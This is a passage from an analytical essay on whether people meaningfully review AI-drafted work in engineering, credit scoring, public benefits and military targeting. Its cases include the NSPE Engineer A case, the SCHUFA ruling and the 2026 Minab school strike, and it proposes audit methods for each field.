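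Rule 11 does not require a lawyer to be involved in drafting a brief. A lawyer who receives a finished brief, checks it thoroughly and signs it has complied, whoever wrote it. An engineer who only reviewed a finished bridge design would not have been in responsible charge, even if the review was excellent and the bridge was sound.

States write this into their own rules. NC Construction News' *Rules regulating how Professional Engineers exercise “Responsible charge” have changed* describes North Carolina's version, which covers work by subcontractors as well as employees. The engineer must have and use the power to change or reject both the work in progress and the final product, and must be able to answer questions about the engineering decisions. In its 2025 guidelines on AI, the North Carolina Board of Examiners for Engineers and Surveyors adds that engineers remain completely responsible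 however much AI contributes. They must keep detailed records, including calculations, drawings, and data inputs and outputs, to show that they were in charge.

These two requirements work well together. If a licensing board asked why the main beam of an AI-designed footbridge is 60 centimeters deep, an engineer could prepare a good answer after the fact, as a lawyer could for a rejected claim. It would be harder to invent a dated series of drawings showing that the engineer set the expected load, rejected a 50-centimeter beam because it would sway, and changed the supports. A lawyer could keep a similar record of the arguments they rejected from an AI tool, but none of the conduct rules described earlier requires one.

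NSPE's ethics board applied its definition to AI in a case about Engineer A, an experienced environmental engineer whose mentor had just retired. Engineer A used AI to write a report on a chemical found in groundwater and to draw up plans for changes at the same site. For the report, Engineer A gathered the material, refined the prompts and checked key facts against journal articles, but gave the plans only a cursory review. The client then found that the plans had misaligned dimensions and lacked safety features required by local rules.

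The board faulted the plans because Engineer A had not kept responsible charge of them. It accepted how Engineer A had checked the report, but objected that the engineer had uploaded the client's information without permission and had left out necessary technical citations. It compared AI to an intern, whose work an engineer should guide with constraints at the start and challenge at the end. Engineer A had no duty to tell the client about the AI unless the contract required it, but the board recommended considering disclosure when AI plays a significant role.

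The two results are harder to reconcile than the board suggests. AI wrote the whole first draft of the report and the engineer reviewed it afterward, which seems to be what the board's definition rules out. One explanation is that the engineer had observed the site for over a year and already understood much of what the report had to cover, so AI mostly supplied the wording. The plans, by contrast, required new choices about layout and safety. But the board instead compared how carefully the engineer had checked each document, which is closer to Rule 11 than the board's own definition is.

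Licensing boards enforce the rule, at least after a disaster. In 1981 two walkways collapsed in a Kansas City hotel and killed 114 people. The steel fabricator had changed the rods that held up the walkways, which doubled the load on a critical connection. The engineers approved the fabricator's drawings without calculating whether the connection would hold. Missouri revoked the licenses of two of them, rejecting the argument that they could leave the connection's design to the fabricator.

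That case is good evidence that an engineer can't shift responsibility to whoever made the drawing. It gives little evidence of how often engineers seal work they didn't control when no structure fails. NSPE's case doesn't show this either, because it interprets a duty without measuring how well engineers perform it.

### When a score is already the decision

SCHUFA, Germany's main credit bureau, supplies banks with scores that estimate how likely people are to repay. In a case that reached the European Union's highest court, an applicant who had been turned down for a loan asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA gave only general information and argued that its customers made the decisions. That may seem true, since a bank employee approves or refuses the loan.

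EU data protection law gives people a right, with some exceptions, not to face significant decisions based solely on automated processing. In December 2023 the Court of Justice held that calculating a credit score can itself be such a decision if a lender "draws strongly" on the score. According to the German court that referred the case, a low score led banks to refuse a loan almost every time.

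The judges were worried about a gap in protection. If only the bank's step counted as the decision, the applicant could not demand an explanation from SCHUFA, which knew how the score worked, and the bank could not give one because it didn't know. Treating the score as the decision closes that gap.

The court rejected a formal split between recommending and deciding. By the same reasoning, an AI memo that recommends who should win would be the real decision if the judge almost always followed it, even though the judge signs every judgment. The court did not say what percentage counts as "strongly". A high rate of agreement also can't show whether a bank's staff obey the score or reach the same conclusion themselves.

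A regulator could test whether a score determines loan decisions by giving loan officers copies of the same files with different scores attached. If a higher score turned most refusals into approvals, the score would be determining the decisions. The proposed trial with drafts for both sides uses the same method, which would be easier to apply to loans than to judges because banks handle so many similar files.

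Under Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in making it. Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision resulted from profiling, the automated evaluation of a person. The Act permits more automated decisions than EU law does and mainly restricts those that use sensitive data, such as health records. But people affected by a significant automated decision must be able to learn about it, comment on it, contest it and get a human to intervene.

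An organization that can show meaningful human involvement avoids those duties, so it has a reason to exaggerate what its staff do. In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled in the case of drivers whose accounts Uber had closed over suspected fraud. Uber said that employees had reviewed the software's findings, but the court was not persuaded that their role was much more than symbolic. Courts can therefore check whether a formal approval involved real review, but only when someone brings a case.

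Polish job centers suggest that the formal power to overrule software can mean little in practice. From 2014 a program sorted unemployed people into three groups that determined what help they could get, and clerks could change the result. Panoptykon, a Polish digital-rights group, found that they did so in fewer than 1 in 100 cases. Some clerks had too little time, and some worried about what their managers would say. Poland later abolished the system. Agreeing that often might have been justified with better software, but a clerk who is afraid to disagree isn't exercising judgment, even when the software is right.

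### The school in Minab

The US military's rule is the vaguest of these. The 2023 version of Directive 3000.09 requires autonomous weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it doesn't define "appropriate". Because the directive governs weapon systems, it doesn't clearly cover software that only recommends a target to a person, who then orders a strike with an ordinary missile.

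The Maven Smart System, made by Palantir, is software of that kind. According to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, it combines radar, satellite images and intercepted communications into one picture of the battlefield, identifies the unit best placed to strike a target, and proposes how to attack. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, reports that it can also suggest targets and help rank them. In effect, AI can draft most of an attack for an officer to approve.

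On February 28, 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, missiles hit an elementary school in the southern city of Minab. Airwars, a group that investigates civilian harm, puts the death toll at at least 157 and has identified 123 of the dead as children aged 13 or younger (*As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a US strike*, 2026). O'Connor (2026) reports in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* that the US and Israel had struck more than 1,000 targets with Maven's help within 24 hours.

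The United States has not officially accepted responsibility. Reuters reported in March that an initial military inquiry had found US forces likely responsible, and in July Democratic senators demanded the full findings within a week (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). The Pentagon still had not released them when O'Connor wrote on November 26.

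Press accounts agree that the intelligence was out of date. The New York Times (2026) reported that the Defense Intelligence Agency had labeled the school building a military target when it passed the information to the headquarters running the war. An analyst had noted changes at the site in 2019, but the people choosing targets missed the note, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which cites the Los Angeles Times.

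Accounts of the Minab strike disagree about AI's role. Albergotti's sources, who include former military officials, blamed the people who build target lists years in advance. O'Connor cites reports that blame both over-reliance on AI and ignored warnings. According to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026), Bloomberg reported in October that Maven had recommended the school site. Palantir has said there is no evidence that its software was at fault.

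These accounts may be less contradictory than they look. People could have left an old label in a database, Maven could have recommended the site because of that label, and officers could have approved it because both the database and Maven identified it as military. Until the Pentagon publishes its findings, no outsider can say how much the recommendation mattered.

David Petraeus, a retired general, believes a human made the final decision. If so, the strike probably met the directive's standard, assuming it applied at all. A human decision did not protect the children, because the person deciding apparently had the wrong information. The error was an omission, which an officer could not find by reading the target file more carefully. But satellite images showed new walls and a separate entrance, and Albergotti mentions that even Iranian business listings included the school.

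Speed is part of the explanation but perhaps not the main part. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that operators have very little time to review each target. Albergotti's sources describe a human review in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike. If each of 1,000 targets needed half an hour of fresh research, the work would take 500 hours, which a large military headquarters could cover with about 63 people working one eight-hour shift. The school had also stood there for years, so somebody could have checked the site long before the war.

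There is little evidence that either the AI or the human review makes strikes safer. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) studied early American experiments with AI targeting in Somalia and found no sign that it had reduced civilian harm. Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that whether a person or a machine decides matters less than "whether anyone checks the answer afterwards". He added that militaries rarely ask for AI features that protect civilians. Palantir has recently begun to emphasize civilian protection, according to TIME's *Palantir's New Pitch* (2026).

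Central Command, which oversees the war, has reportedly tightened its procedures and now uses more AI to verify intelligence (The Yeshiva World's *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike* (2026)). This could help a great deal if the AI searches new images and public sources, but it will confirm the mistake if it only checks the database that contained the old label.

### What could replace an opponent

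Courts catch many AI errors because the other side has a reason to look for them, filings are usually public, and there are often weeks to check them. Other fields can't rely on all three conditions, so they need other ways to catch errors.

Doctors usually have enough time for routine notes and messages, but nobody argues against the draft, and medical records are private. A hospital could occasionally plant an error in an AI draft, see whether the doctor catches it, and stop the message before it reaches the patient. Airports do this with baggage screeners, whose X-ray machines sometimes display a weapon that isn't in the bag. The hospital would learn how often its doctors catch errors, the kind of figure Williams found missing in law. It would have to keep the tests rare, or doctors might waste time hunting for planted mistakes.

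Someone refused a loan or a treatment has a strong reason to object but often can't see how the software reached its answer. An explanation helps only those who know enough to challenge it. To protect people who never appeal, the bank or insurer could also have a second person decide a random sample of refused cases again from the original file, without seeing the software's score or the first decision.

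Engineering needs the fewest changes. Designs take months, local officials keep the drawings, and the builder may notice a dimension that doesn't fit, but neither the officials nor the builder necessarily repeats the calculations. For larger or riskier buildings, Germany requires an independent checking engineer (*Prüfingenieur*) to verify the structural design. This check is expensive because it comes close to redoing the research behind a legal brief.

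In war all three safeguards are missing. The people at a target can't answer the case against them, the file is secret and the decision may be urgent. A military could assign a separate team to argue that each preplanned target is civilian, using current images and public sources and without seeing the target's existing label. In Minab an internet search might have been enough to make that argument. The team would still work for the same commanders, so it would be less independent than an opposing lawyer.

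Publishing what went wrong could replace some of the public record. *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), a commentary, criticizes the lack of any rule requiring the Pentagon to pause, commission an independent audit and account publicly after grave civilian harm. A pause would come too late for the first victims, but it could prevent another strike based on the same stale data. When a target appears suddenly, even a good internal opponent may have only minutes. It would be more honest for officers to follow the FDA's approach to emergencies and not treat a quick approval as an independent review.

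The table sets out each field's current test and the evidence for it.

| Field | What AI may draft | Who must decide | Test that a person decided | Evidence that the test works |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Messages to patients, California | The message | A licensed or certified provider, unless the message carries an AI notice | The provider read and reviewed it | Weak; doctors in a simulation missed most planted errors |
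| Clinical recommendations, FDA | Recommendations and report summaries | The clinician | The clinician can review the basis independently | Mixed; doctors shown sources still accepted some wrong answers |
| Insurance denials, California | An assessment of the request | A licensed, competent professional | The professional considered the patient's history and circumstances | Little; time logs can expose denials nobody considered |
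| Prescription renewals, Utah pilot | The renewal | A doctor at first, then the AI | Doctors review the first 250 in each drug class | It can limit the likely error rate, but may miss rare dangers |
| Engineering | Reports and designs | The engineer who seals them | The engineer controlled the work throughout and can explain it | Boards have punished failures; no error rates |
| Credit and public decisions, EU and UK | A score or recommendation | A person, or software with safeguards | The decider does not draw strongly on the score (EU); human involvement is meaningful (UK) | Courts can look behind formal approval, but only if someone sues |
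| War, United States | Targets and plans of attack | Commanders and operators | They can exercise "appropriate" judgment | No public evidence that it prevents mistakes like Minab |
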